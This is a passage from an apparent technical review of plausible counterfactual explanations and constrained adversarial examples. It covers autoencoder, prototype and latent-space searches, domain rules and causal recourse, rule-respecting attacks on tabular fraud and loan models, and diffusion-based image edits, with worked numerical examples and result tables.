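### Reconstruction error and class prototypes

An autoencoder trained on real records tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. A search can therefore add a penalty for reconstruction error,

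γ · |x′ − AE(x′)|²

where AE(x′) is the rebuilt version of x′. This requires no explicit density, only a good autoencoder.

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, show how the penalty can fail. A search with the penalty turned a handwritten 5 into an image that the model labelled 3 but that still looked more like a 5. The autoencoder could rebuild the image because it resembled digits in general, and the penalty did not require it to resemble a 3.

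This penalty also has trouble with small perturbations. Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder changed ordinary photographs far more than an attack needed to, so reconstruction error may hardly distinguish an adversarial example from an ordinary photograph.

Van Looveren and Klaise add a term that pulls the search towards a prototype of the target class:

1. Have the model label a sample of training records.
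2. Encode the records, and for each class average the codes of the K records closest to the original input. This average is the prototype.
3. Choose the nearest prototype that belongs to a different class from the original.
4. Penalise the squared distance between the code of x′ and that prototype.

They give the example of a house that a model values at less than £500,000. Adding bedrooms without adding floor space might push the valuation above that figure, and the altered house would still be fairly close to houses in general. But houses worth more than £500,000 are larger, so the prototype term penalises the altered house for not resembling them.

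The prototype also reduces the number of model calls the search needs when the model is a black box. Estimating the gradient for a 28 × 28 pixel digit takes 1,568 calls per step. The prototype gives the search a direction, so the search can skip this estimate and call the model once per step to check whether the prediction has changed.

These terms are penalties rather than hard constraints, so the final record may be implausible or may not even get the target label. Artelt and Hammer point out that the weights need extensive tuning and a good autoencoder is difficult to train with little data. The prototype is also an average, so it favours typical members of the class over unusual ones. Because the model assigns the labels in the first step, records that it misclassifies can distort the prototype.

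### Searching a generative model's code

A method can search only among records that a generative model produces, instead of penalising implausible ones. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) introduced C-CHVAE, which looks for the smallest change to an autoencoder's latent code that changes the decision. An adversarial attack can have the same objective.

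The "conditional" in the method's full name refers to features that must stay fixed, such as age. The autoencoder learns how the other features are distributed for people with the same fixed ones:

1. Encode the applicant's changeable features, given her fixed ones.
2. Draw random codes near hers, and gradually widen the region they come from.
3. Decode each one into a full record, keeping her fixed features.
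4. Stop when the model approves a decoded record.

In the loan example, an autoencoder with a one-number code could learn the line along which savings are 0.9 times income. Moving up this line raises both together, so the search would return (2, 1.8) without evaluating (2, 0). Measuring distance in the code also avoids having to define a distance between records by hand, which helps with features such as occupation, where it is unclear how far apart two values are.

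Pawelczyk and colleagues call the resulting counterfactuals "faithful", meaning faithful to the data rather than to what the model has learned. They also measured how difficult the changes would be by how far each feature's percentile in the population shifts. In their hypothetical example, a 22-year-old without a degree has to raise her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000, moving from the 40th percentile to the 95th. In their 2019 experiments, counterfactuals that were more faithful to the data were also more difficult to reach.

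The search can find only records that the generator has learned to produce, so if the generator learned little about surgeons with no savings, the search may never find one. Even decoding the applicant's own code returns a slightly different person, and the model's decision about that person may differ. *TABCF* (2024) reports that C-CHVAE and similar methods convert categorical features by steps such as rounding, which biases them towards changing some types of feature over others. For example, rounding can undo a small step away from "renting", while a small change in income remains.

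### CF-OPT and structured prediction

In structured prediction, a model outputs a plan whose parts must fit together, such as the steps of a route, instead of a label. *CF-OPT* (Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues, 2024) explains systems in which a neural network predicts costs and a solver finds the lowest-cost plan. In its main example, the input is a 96 × 96 pixel image of a map from the game Warcraft. The network predicts the cost of crossing each area, and the solver finds the lowest-cost route from the top left corner to the bottom right.

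A counterfactual is then a changed map that leads to a different choice of route. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A relative explanation makes a chosen alternative at least as good as the original route, while an absolute explanation makes it the best route of all. An ε-explanation needs no chosen alternative and makes the original route's cost exceed the best route's by at least a fraction ε. Suppose that on the changed map the original route costs 12, the chosen alternative costs 11 and a third route costs 10. The map is then a relative explanation but not an absolute one, and it is an ε-explanation for any ε up to 0.2.

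Searching over pixels produced maps with a different best route and no visible change in the terrain, much like adversarial examples. CF-OPT therefore searches over the code z of a variational autoencoder, whose training makes the codes of real maps roughly follow a standard Gaussian distribution. It minimises

d(x, D(z)) + β(|z| − C)²

subject to the condition on the routes, where D(z) is the decoded map. C is the typical length of a code, about 8 for a code of 64 numbers.

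The second term doesn't reward high density, because that would pull the search towards a point that resembles no real map. A Gaussian is densest at its centre, where |z| is 0, but in 64 dimensions more than 99% of codes have a length between 6 and 10. Density methods in general have this problem when there are many dimensions, because the most probable point can be very untypical.

Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues also had to change how they trained the autoencoder, because a rebuilt map can look right and still lead the network to predict different costs, which may change the best route before the search begins. They added a penalty for differences between the costs predicted from the original and rebuilt maps, which made the routes more stable in their 2024 tests.

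Their tests also confirmed that reconstruction error is a weak measure. On 40 maps from CF-OPT and 40 from the pixel search, it separated the two groups less well than a measure based on routes. For the route-based measure, they rebuilt each changed map and calculated how much worse its chosen route was than the best route on the rebuilt map. Rebuilding tends to erase an adversarial perturbation, and the route that depended on it then becomes a poor choice.

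In another comparison, increasing β raised the total loss sharply with a density term but hardly at all with a term based on typical length. Part of that difference arises because the total loss includes the penalty. With β at 10, a typical code adds about 640 to the loss under the density term and close to nothing under the length term.

CF-OPT works only with continuous inputs and may stop at a local optimum. It also depends on an autoencoder, since Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues used one both to search for plausible counterfactuals and to measure their plausibility.

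### What plausibility costs in closeness

In recent comparisons, plausible counterfactuals are usually further from the original input, but how much further varies widely. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) compares its own method with two others on two time-series datasets, one of artificial curves and one of heartbeat recordings. The plausibility column gives a distance between the shapes of series, allowing for differences in timing, and lower is better.

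| Dataset | Method | Share that changed the prediction | Sum of absolute changes | Plausibility distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curves | New method | 100% | 9.87 | 0.19 |
| Artificial curves | Glacier | 36% | 4.06 | 1.42 |
| Artificial curves | M-CELS | 23% | 1.50 | 2.40 |
| Heartbeats | New method | 100% | 1.45 | 0.02 |
| Heartbeats | Glacier | 23% | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Heartbeats | M-CELS | 97% | 0.25 | 0.30 |

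Most of these rows are hard to compare because a method can easily keep its changes small if it often fails to change the prediction. The fairest comparison is with M-CELS on heartbeats, where both methods nearly always changed the prediction. The new method's changes were about six times as large as M-CELS's, but its plausibility distance was about 19 times smaller.

Plausibility added less distance in a larger comparison on tabular data. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions, and none was best on every measure. Among methods that explain individual decisions, CADEX, which adapts a gradient attack and does not model the data, produced the closest counterfactuals. The next closest came from C-CHVAE and PPCEF, which uses a neural network that can calculate densities, and these counterfactuals also had high densities. A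 good model of the data can apparently avoid much of the extra distance.

However, PPCEF had an advantage because the benchmark scored plausibility with the same type of density model that PPCEF uses in its search. Speed also differed widely. C-CHVAE took 11.7 seconds on average, and the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise took 474 seconds.

*PAR* (2026) also concludes that higher plausibility often requires giving up closeness. Its figures are less useful for measuring this tradeoff, because it scored its own method and the competing methods with different density models, using features divided into ranges for its own method and the original features for the others. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets and found that plausible counterfactuals tended to be less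 diverse, especially where features were strongly related. In the loan example, requiring savings to match income leaves the applicant with little choice about how to change them.

The extra distance may also make explanations more stable. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, worried that two similar applicants could get very different advice, and found evidence that plausible counterfactuals vary less than the closest ones. One of their theorems is weaker support for this than it may seem. It shows that if random noise with a variance of 1 is added to each of d features, the closest counterfactual under a linear model moves by an expected squared distance of d − 1, which is only slightly less than the d that the applicant moves.

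P²CE provides the clearest evidence that plausibility can require little extra change. De Oliveira and colleagues compared it with MAPOCAM and DiCE. MAPOCAM is the earlier algorithm that P²CE extends and has no outlier filter, while DiCE looks for a varied set of counterfactuals. They measured the average change, the largest change and the number of features changed, and combined these into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table shows this score and the share of counterfactuals that were outliers, for 50 people per dataset. Taiwan is a dataset on credit-card defaults.

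| Dataset and model | MAPOCAM | DiCE | P²CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, boosted trees | 0.53, 4% | 0.31, 20% | 0.52, 4% |
| Taiwan, boosted trees | 0.65, 13% | 0.41, 83% | 0.64, 6% |
| Adult, boosted trees | 0.58, 14% | 0.35, 90% | 0.48, 1% |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.45, 14% | 0.24, 20% | 0.44, 5% |
| Taiwan, neural network | 0.41, 11% | 0.27, 93% | 0.39, 1% |
| Adult, neural network | 0.42, 58% | 0.27, 87% | 0.40, 11% |

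In five of the six cases, P²CE scored within 0.02 of MAPOCAM, usually with far fewer outliers. In the sixth, Adult with boosted trees, it scored 0.10 lower. P²CE was also much faster with neural networks, taking 0.8 seconds on the Taiwan data compared with 119 for MAPOCAM.

The outlier figures are somewhat biased towards P²CE, because the detector that scored the results was closely related to the one P²CE used in its search. The scoring detector treated 5% of records as outliers by assumption, so about one real person in 20 would fail it. In three of the six cases, P²CE's counterfactuals failed less often than real people would, which suggests that its filter excludes some unusual but possible people along with the impossible ones.

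De Oliveira and colleagues also list the counterfactuals for one person in the Adult data, who was unmarried, had no degree and worked 30 hours a week. All four of DiCE's suggestions were outliers, and two of them involved working 97 hours a week. P²CE found three plausible ways to change the prediction, all of which required getting married. The person would also have to work 52 hours a week, get a degree, or work 36 hours a week and make a capital gain of $7,520. The data contain plenty of married people with degrees, so no outlier detector would flag the suggestion to get married and get a degree. A bank that did not want to give such advice would have to rule it out explicitly.

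## Keeping changes plausible with domain rules and causal structure

An outlier filter like the one de Oliveira and colleagues used does not rule out advice to get married. A record can also resemble thousands of real ones and still be impossible, for instance if a loan's monthly payment is slightly too low for its amount and interest rate. Some researchers therefore require changes to obey explicit rules about what people can do and which records can exist. Others add that rules for individual features are not enough, because changing one thing about a person usually changes others.

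### How rules enter the search

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, set out a common form of the search:

minimise cost(δ), subject to h(x + δ) ≠ h(x), x + δ in P, and δ in F

Here δ is the change to the record x, and h gives the model's decision. P is the set of plausible records, which density and latent-space methods estimate from data. F is the set of actionable changes, those the person could make.

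The usual rules cover:

- fixed features such as race, for which δ must be zero;
- one-way features such as age, for which δ cannot be negative;
- valid categories, so that nobody is 60% tenant and 40% homeowner;
- relations between features, such as a limit on open accounts to the total number of accounts;
- conditions on when a change is possible, such as heart surgery only after medication has brought the patient's blood pressure under control.

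A search can apply these rules by leaving out fixed features, setting a lower bound for age, rejecting candidates that break a rule, or adding a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. A program can also repair candidates. Models usually store a category as a column for each option, with a 1 for the option that applies and 0 for the rest. If a candidate has a mix of values in those columns, the program can set the largest to 1 and the others to 0.

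*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* introduced DANCE, a method that combines these approaches. Experts can hold features fixed and set bounds on others, and DANCE rejects candidates that break these limits. It represents relations between features as a graph, with arrows pointing from features to those that depend on them. Experts can draw all or part of the graph, and an algorithm learns the rest from data. Experts' rules override learned ones when the two conflict.

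In its linear form, DANCE predicts each dependent feature from the features that point to it, then penalises the squared difference between the predicted and actual values. Suppose savings are normally 0.3 times income. A candidate with an income of 56 and savings of 12 would be 4.8 below the expected savings of 16.8, while one with an income of 50 and savings of 15 would have no savings penalty. Another form uses the probability of each value given the values it depends on, which can exclude combinations such as a pregnant man. The search balances the penalty against the size of the change, the number of features changed and the variety of the suggestions.

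DANCE had the best average plausibility rank of eight methods across 140 datasets (2.54, compared with 3.55 for the next best). It was also significantly better than the others at changing few features and at finding records that the model classified confidently. But the benchmark measured plausibility with the same kind of penalty that DANCE minimises. The benchmark also used graphs learned from data, because nobody could write expert rules for 140 datasets, so it did not test whether expert knowledge helps.

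Plausibility was about 20% higher with DANCE's plausibility penalty than without it, but DANCE changed more features and produced less varied suggestions. The model's confidence in the new class was also about 10% lower. The additional feature changes are expected, because a change to one feature requires changes to those that depend on it.

Marketing specialists did write the rules in a separate test with Freshmail, a Polish company that sends marketing emails for other businesses. They specified how features such as the sending hour, emojis and numbers in the subject line should fit together, and a model predicted whether a campaign would do badly. DANCE could not change a campaign's topic or the body of the message. It found a change that flipped the prediction for 3,248 of 5,000 campaigns, usually by changing only one feature. For a cosmetics campaign, it suggested removing the percentage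 sign and emoji from the subject line and sending the email at 8 a.m. instead of 11. These results don't show that more people would open the emails, because they are only changes in the predictions of a model that was right 67% of the time.

### Letting effects follow from causes

A counterfactual that obeys all these rules may still be poor advice because, as Karimi and colleagues point out, it describes a different record, not the actions that would produce it. They study recourse, the actions a person can take to get a better decision, and model each action as a change to a cause, which in turn changes its effects.

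Suppose a bank approves applicants whose income plus twice their savings is at least 80, in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 12 scores 40 + 24 = 64, which is 16 too low. If her savings stay fixed, her income must rise by 16, to 56, for the bank to approve her.

But if people save 30% of their income, a raise will also increase her savings. Each extra unit of income adds 1 to her score directly. It also adds 0.3 to her savings, which adds another 0.6 to the score, for a total of 1.6. She needs a raise of only 16/1.6, or 10. Her income becomes 50, her savings become 15, and her score becomes 80.

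The general method uses a structural causal model, which has an equation for each feature. Here the equation is savings = 0.3 × income + u, where u stands for everything else that affects this person's savings. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find u from the applicant's current record. It is 12 − 0.3 × 40, or 0.
2. Change her income to 50.
3. Recalculate her savings from the equation, with the same u. They are 0.3 × 50 + 0, or 15.

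Keeping u matters because it differs between people. An applicant with the same income but savings of 15 has a u of 3 and needs a raise of only 6.25. DANCE's linear penalty has no u term, so it would count her extra savings as slightly implausible even before she changed anything.

Actions can also replace a causal relationship or add to it. Suppose the first applicant gets a raise of 5 and a family gift of 4. If she keeps saving 0.3 of her income, her savings rise by 1.5 from the raise and 4 from the gift, to 17.5, and her score reaches 80. A method that sets savings to 12 + 4 would remove the effect of income on savings and predict a score of 77. Karimi and colleagues recommend deciding which kind of action applies before the search. For example, an insulin injection adds to whatever the body produces, while a greenhouse can replace the effect of altitude on temperature.

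The applicant could also leave her income alone and increase her savings by 8. Whether this is easier than a raise of 10 depends on how one measures effort. In a similar example, Karimi and colleagues divided each change by the feature's range in the data. By that measure, a $10,000 raise took about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to savings.

A feature that nobody can change directly may still change through its causes. A credit score, for example, may rise when someone pays off a debt. Karimi and colleagues call such features mutable but non-actionable, and their method lets these features change only when their causes change. For an immutable feature, the method rules out changes to both the feature and its causes.

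Advice that assumes all other features stay constant can fail, as well as require too much. Karimi and colleagues give the example of farmers trying to increase a rice field's yield. A model might predict a higher yield at a higher altitude if the temperature stays the same, but the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude. If the cold reduces the yield by more than the altitude increases it, moving the field uphill will lower the yield. Karimi and colleagues prove that following a counterfactual's advice is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't affect other features.

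In 2020, Karimi and colleagues tested their causal method on the German Credit dataset, using gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. They treated gender as fixed, let age only increase, and let the repayment period change only as a result of changes to other features. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classified as risky, the usual method's advice was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. By their measure, the causal method's advice took 42% less effort.

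Across 50 people, the usual advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. The researchers estimated the causal equations by linear regression and used them to calculate the effects of each action. The results therefore show how much effort people could save if the equations were correct, but they don't show whether the equations were correct.

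### What one must know about causes

The calculation for the loan applicant requires knowing that income affects savings and by how much. It also assumes that no hidden factor affects both and that the relationship will stay the same while she acts. The table shows what would happen if the bank recommended a raise of 10 but the true effect of income on savings was not 0.3.

| Savings added by each extra 1 of income | Savings after a raise of 10 | Score | Raise she needs |
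|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 84 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 76 | 13.3 |
| 0 | 12 | 74 | 16 |
| −0.1 | 11 | 72 | 20 |

A higher income could reduce savings if the better-paid job were in a more expensive city. It could also have no effect on savings, even if people with higher incomes had more savings. For example, wealthy parents might pay for an education that leads to a good job and also give their children money. Records of income and savings alone can't distinguish this case from one in which income increases savings. For this reason, DANCE's developers describe the graphs they learned from data as models of plausibility, not of causes.

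*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that a wrong causal model can lead to ineffective or needlessly demanding advice. One of its remedies is to estimate how an action would affect people similar to the applicant, instead of predicting its exact effect on her. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which reviews this work, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. However, knowing only which features affect which is enough for a probabilistic method to find actions that are likely to work.

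In the loan example, suppose the bank is uncertain about the effect and models it as a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A raise of 10 would then have only a 50% chance of being enough, while a raise of 12.6 would have a 95% chance. The safer raise is larger, but still smaller than the 16 the applicant would need if her savings stayed fixed.

Better causal knowledge does not prevent every failure. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), existing methods also assume that the predictive model stays the same and that only the applicant's own actions change her situation. If the bank increased its threshold from 80 to 82 while she was looking for a better job, a raise of 10 would no longer be enough.

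### Valid adversarial examples outside images

Rules also determine which adversarial examples are valid when the input is not an image. Slightly altering a loan record, unlike a photograph, may make its fields inconsistent, and the bank's software may reject the record before it reaches the model. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula that links a loan's monthly payment to its amount, interest rate and term. For $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the payment is $332. If the amount changes to $11,000 and the rate and term stay the same, the payment must change to $365.

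*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) collected rules for five kinds of data. For example, a web address must be at least as long as the host name it contains, and some network packets cannot exceed 1,500 bytes. The botnet data alone had 360 such rules.

For software, the rules are harder to write down. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the programs themselves, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a detector computes from them. Valid changes to a program cannot reach every part of the feature space, so a test that changes the numbers directly may produce a list that no working program would have. The size of a change also matters less than it does for images, because an attacker's targets do not look at the program's code. The paper proves that any robust detector is equivalent to one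 that computes suitable features and scores them monotonically, so the score moves in only one direction as the features increase.

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues attacked five neural network designs and counted any attack that produced an invalid input as a failure. On loan data, the accuracy of one network fell from 69.5% to 7.9% under attack. With adversarial training, it fell only from 73.9% to 70.3%. On malware data, all five networks kept at least 93% accuracy under attack, even without adversarial training. But the malware records had 24,222 features, most of which were involved in every rule, so the attacks may have failed because valid changes were hard to find.

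For networks with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules did not predict robustness to attacks that followed them. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues examined why the choice of test matters so much. They tested the same neural networks in four ways, with the same limit on the size of changes:

- allow any change;
- allow any change, then discard the invalid records;
- enforce the main rules during the search;
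- enforce those rules and change only fields that an attacker could plausibly control.

The table shows how many valid records changed the model's answer, averaged over three runs. It also shows PR-AUC, which scores how well a model ranks rare bad cases above ordinary ones, from 0 to 1. Lending Club contains loans, while the other two datasets contain payments.

| Dataset | Measure | No attack | Any change | Invalid records discarded | Main rules enforced | Rules and attacker's fields |
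|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | Valid changed answers | – | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Lending Club | PR-AUC | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | Valid changed answers | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | PR-AUC | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | Valid changed answers | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Sparkov | PR-AUC | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

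Discarding invalid records made all three models look almost unaffected by attacks. For Lending Club, this was badly misleading, because a search that followed the domain rules found thousands of valid records that changed the model's prediction. Few attacks had survived the filter because an unrestricted search rarely produces valid records.

For IEEE-CIS, the unrestricted test overstated how much attackers could harm the model's performance. PR-AUC fell to 0.075 when any change was allowed, but only to 0.412 when attackers could change just the fields they might control. The model apparently relied on information that Zeng and colleagues assumed attackers could not alter. For Lending Club, restricting the fields made all of the changed answers valid, because it stopped the search from breaking rules that the payment formula did not cover. The total number of changed answers was about 2,830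 in both tests.

The choice of test can also affect which model a bank would pick. With a different attack on IEEE-CIS, a neural network was the most robust of three models when any change was allowed, and boosted trees were the least. When Zeng and colleagues discarded the invalid records, the order reversed. The neural network's score after this filtering was 0.432, almost the same as its score without an attack, so the new ranking probably reflects ordinary accuracy more than robustness.

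Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, found a similar problem with a model that detects network intrusions. One attack changed 81.8% of the model's answers when it ignored the rules and 42.9% when it had to use valid categories and whole numbers. In the unrestricted test, columns that should have contained only 0 or 1 reached values as high as 247,739.

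Their evaluation tool, AURORA, gives such records very little weight, which reduced the 81.8% to an effective 0.12%. It then combines several measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. The model scored 83 with the unrestricted attacks and 65 with the valid ones. In the worst case, the scores were 73 and 13. The model looked safer under the unrestricted attacks because AURORA discounted the invalid inputs and those attacks had found few realistic failures.

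The rules explain only part of the difference between 73 and 13, because the valid tests included an additional attack designed for tabular data. Without that attack, the worst-case score for the valid tests would be about 56 by the same formula, which reduces the gap from 60 points to about 17.

### Whose rules they are

All these results depend on rules that someone chose. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that 44 of 53 studies considered whether changed records were feasible, but in very different levels of detail. According to the paper, incomplete rules can let invalid records through, and poorly specified ones can exclude too much.

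Both problems occur in the work described here. Simonetto and colleagues limited each feature of the loan data to its range in the training data, so a new applicant with a higher income than any in that data would count as invalid. Silva and colleagues treated a record with no active category as invalid, although they knew that real records can have none when a category lacks its own column. Their rules also did not cover relations between features. For IEEE-CIS, the PR-AUC of 0.412 is reassuring only if Zeng and colleagues are right about which fields an attacker can control.

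Expert rules can also make advice look better supported than it is. In the email test, the recommended sending hours differed significantly between campaigns aimed at businesses and at consumers, and DANCE's developers took this as evidence that the advice matched industry practice. But the specialists had written their own beliefs about sending times into the rules. If those beliefs were wrong, the advice would still reflect them, because DANCE removes learned relationships that conflict with an expert's rule.

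Karimi and colleagues reply that leaving out causal rules is also an assumption. A method that changes income and holds savings fixed assumes either that income does not affect savings or that the applicant can keep savings constant without extra effort. This is the same as choosing the row with an effect of zero in the table of possible effects. That choice is no better justified by default than the others, and it fails if the true effect is negative.

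Learning the rules from data does not avoid the problem either. The algorithm that DANCE used for its benchmark assumes that relationships are linear and contain no cycles, and that the noise is not normally distributed. DANCE's developers acknowledge that a missing arrow in the graph can let implausible records through, while a false one can exclude valid records. They recommend expert review of the graph when the stakes are high. An expert can read and object to a rule such as "savings are 0.3 times income" more easily than a density estimate.

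These replies justify using explicit rules, but they don't show that any particular rule is correct. Some rules are much easier to check than others. A bank can test the payment formula on its existing loans, and a single valid loan that breaks the formula would mean it needs correcting. The bank would need to follow people who got a raise, and account for other changes in their lives, to find out how much of the raise they save. Without that evidence, it can repeat the search under several plausible assumptions, as Zeng and colleagues did with their four tests, and report how much the answer changes.

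## Plausible edits to images and their use as test shifts

Nobody can write down a formula for the pixel values that make a stop sign, as a bank can for the link between a loan's monthly payment and its amount. An unconstrained search for pixel changes that alter a classifier's answer usually produces an adversarial example. To get changes that people can recognise, researchers edit images with a generative model trained on real pictures. These edits can explain a classifier's answer. They can also test the classifier, since adding fog to every photograph in a test set, for example, deliberately creates a distribution shift.

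### Adding noise and taking it away

Many recent methods use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, it receives mixtures of a picture x and random noise,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

and learns to predict the noise. The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. A simple way to edit a photograph with such a model has five steps:

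1. Mix the photograph with noise up to a chosen level.
2. Let the network predict the noise, and subtract it to get a rough estimate x̂ of a clean picture.
3. Calculate which changes would increase log p(target class | x̂) − C · d(x̂, x). The first term comes from the classifier, and the second penalises distance from the original photograph.
4. Adjust the predicted noise in that direction, and remove a small part of it from the mixture.
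5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

The first step makes the edit less likely to be an adversarial perturbation. If a is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise. On a scale from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 8/255 changes each value by about 0.06. Mixing shrinks this to 0.05 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The network fills in the fine detail from what it has learned about real pictures, so it tends to leave the perturbation out. Too little noise leaves the sign's octagonal outline in place, so it cannot become a circle, while too much also changes the trees behind the sign.

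The third step is difficult because ordinary classifiers learn from clean photographs and are unreliable on noisy ones. An early method called DiME estimates a clean picture through a separate round of denoising at every step, which takes about 1,800 steps per edit (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026, *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*). FastDiME uses a rough estimate like the one in step 2, which makes it about 20 times faster than DiME (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026, *CounterFlow*). Another method first attacks the classifier, then uses the diffusion model to turn the perturbation into a visible change.

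Denoising can still produce unrealistic images if the classifier's term is too strong. Oueslati and colleagues tested L-DVCE, a denoising method that edits an image's compressed code, by adding smiles to celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. As they raised the weight on the target class, the faces developed glowing teeth and white patches.

### Steering with concepts

In July 2026, Oueslati and colleagues proposed C-VCE, which steers the edit with named concepts. They built a layer into the denoising network that estimates whether each listed concept, such as "smiling" or "young", is present, and they trained the network to predict both the noise and the concepts.

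To edit a face, the user switches a concept on or off. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the user's concepts c′ and once with the concepts c that it infers from the picture. C-VCE then exaggerates the difference:

guided noise = (1 + w) · noise(c′) − w · noise(c)

If the two predictions for some value are 0.3 and 0.2, and w is 3, the guided noise is 4 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.2, or 0.6.

C-VCE also calculates the noise, (x_t − √a · x)/√(1 − a), that would restore the original picture if removed from the current mixture. At each step, it removes the guided noise where a classifier's gradient is above a threshold, and this restoring noise everywhere else. Adding a smile can therefore change the mouth and leave the background as it was in the original.

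The table compares the two methods at adding a smile. The realism score compares features of edited and real pictures, and lower is better.

| Measure | L-DVCE | C-VCE |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the classifier's answer | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Average absolute change | 0.0227 | 0.0156 |
| Realism score (sFID) | 11.65 | 11.42 |
| Still recognisable as the same person | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Face detector failed | 3.84% | 2.44% |

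C-VCE's changes were 31% smaller than L-DVCE's, but it changed slightly fewer answers. Their realism scores hardly differed. Oueslati and colleagues also varied the strength of both methods and found that C-VCE made smaller changes at any given success rate, so its advantage does not depend on one favourable setting. When they pushed L-DVCE to change every answer, its realism score rose above 24.

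The concepts come from the generator, and the classifier's gradient only helps determine where the image may change. The result therefore shows what the generator has learned about smiles, but the classifier may rely on something else.

The generator's biases matter more when the user asks for an unusual edit. When Oueslati and colleagues asked for beards on women, who rarely have them in CelebA, L-DVCE changed the classifier's answer in 75% of cases and C-VCE in only 1.3%. They see this as a strength because C-VCE avoids edits that conflict with the data. But bearded women exist, and someone testing how a model handles them would get almost unedited photographs from C-VCE and might wrongly conclude that the model handles beards well. When the researchers asked for a male face, C-VCE kept long hair, which some men in the data have, but changed features such as make-up that correlate more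 strongly with sex.

### Moving an image from one class to another

CounterFlow, published in October 2026, does not start by adding noise. It trains a network to move a picture directly from one class to another:

1. Choose two classes, and draw a batch of pictures that the classifier assigns to each.
2. Pair each picture x₀ in the first batch with the most similar picture x₁ in the second, comparing the codes that an autoencoder gives them.
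3. Pick a random time t between 0 and 1, and blend the pair into x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t · x₁.
4. Train the network v to predict the difference x₁ − x₀ from the blend, the time and the two classes.

If a pixel value is 0.2 in a picture of a cat and 0.6 in the matching picture of a dog, v should be 0.4 at that pixel all the way from cat to dog. To edit a new picture of a cat, the method takes 40 steps and adds a fortieth of v at each step. The new picture has no matching dog, so v reflects what the network learned from many pairs.

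The full objective adds a term for the classifier:

|v − (x₁ − x₀)|² + λ · t · (classifier's loss for the target class a small step further on)

The factor t gives the classifier more weight towards the end of the path, and λ sets the classifier's overall weight. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, where the classifier is 94.8% accurate. C3LT is an older method that needs a separate model for each pair of classes.

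| Method | Reached the target class | Distance from real pictures of the target class | Distance from real pictures of the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3LT | 99.0% | 115.0 | 153.4 |
| CounterFlow, λ = 0.1 | 100.0% | 62.5 | 117.0 |
| CounterFlow, λ = 0.5 | 100.0% | 74.0 | 121.8 |
| Without the classifier's term | 68.9% | 67.6 | 112.9 |
| With only the classifier's term | 48.9% | 444.9 | 406.1 |

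FastDiME reached the target class only 16% of the time. On handwritten digits, CounterFlow succeeded 99.6% of the time and produced the most realistic results, although another method, LeapFactual, stayed closer to the originals. Counterfactuals for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded less often (83.5%) but were more realistic.

Both distances in the table are Fréchet Inception Distances (FID). To calculate one, researchers extract features from two sets of pictures with a trained network, then compare the averages and spreads of the features. With a single feature, the FID is

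(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Sevellec and colleagues use the score in the last column to measure closeness, but it compares whole sets of images, so it would stay the same if every edited cat were swapped with the edit of a different cat. Their examples keep the backgrounds and colours of the originals, but the distance between each picture and its own edit would be better evidence of closeness.

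In most of their examples, the classifier's output changed early on the path, and the remaining steps made the picture look more like the target class. So the final picture contains many edits that were not needed to change the output, which was Freiesleben's worry about distant counterfactuals. Stopping as soon as the output changed would avoid this, but the picture might then still look like a cat.

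The classifier's term also raised the success rate from 68.9% to 100%. Some of the extra successes could come from faint patterns that suit this classifier rather than from more complete edits. Testing the images on independently trained networks would help distinguish the two.

### Asking for a shift in words

All these methods edit a picture to change a model's answer. Testing whether a model can cope with fog instead requires an edit that does not change the correct label and does not depend on the model.

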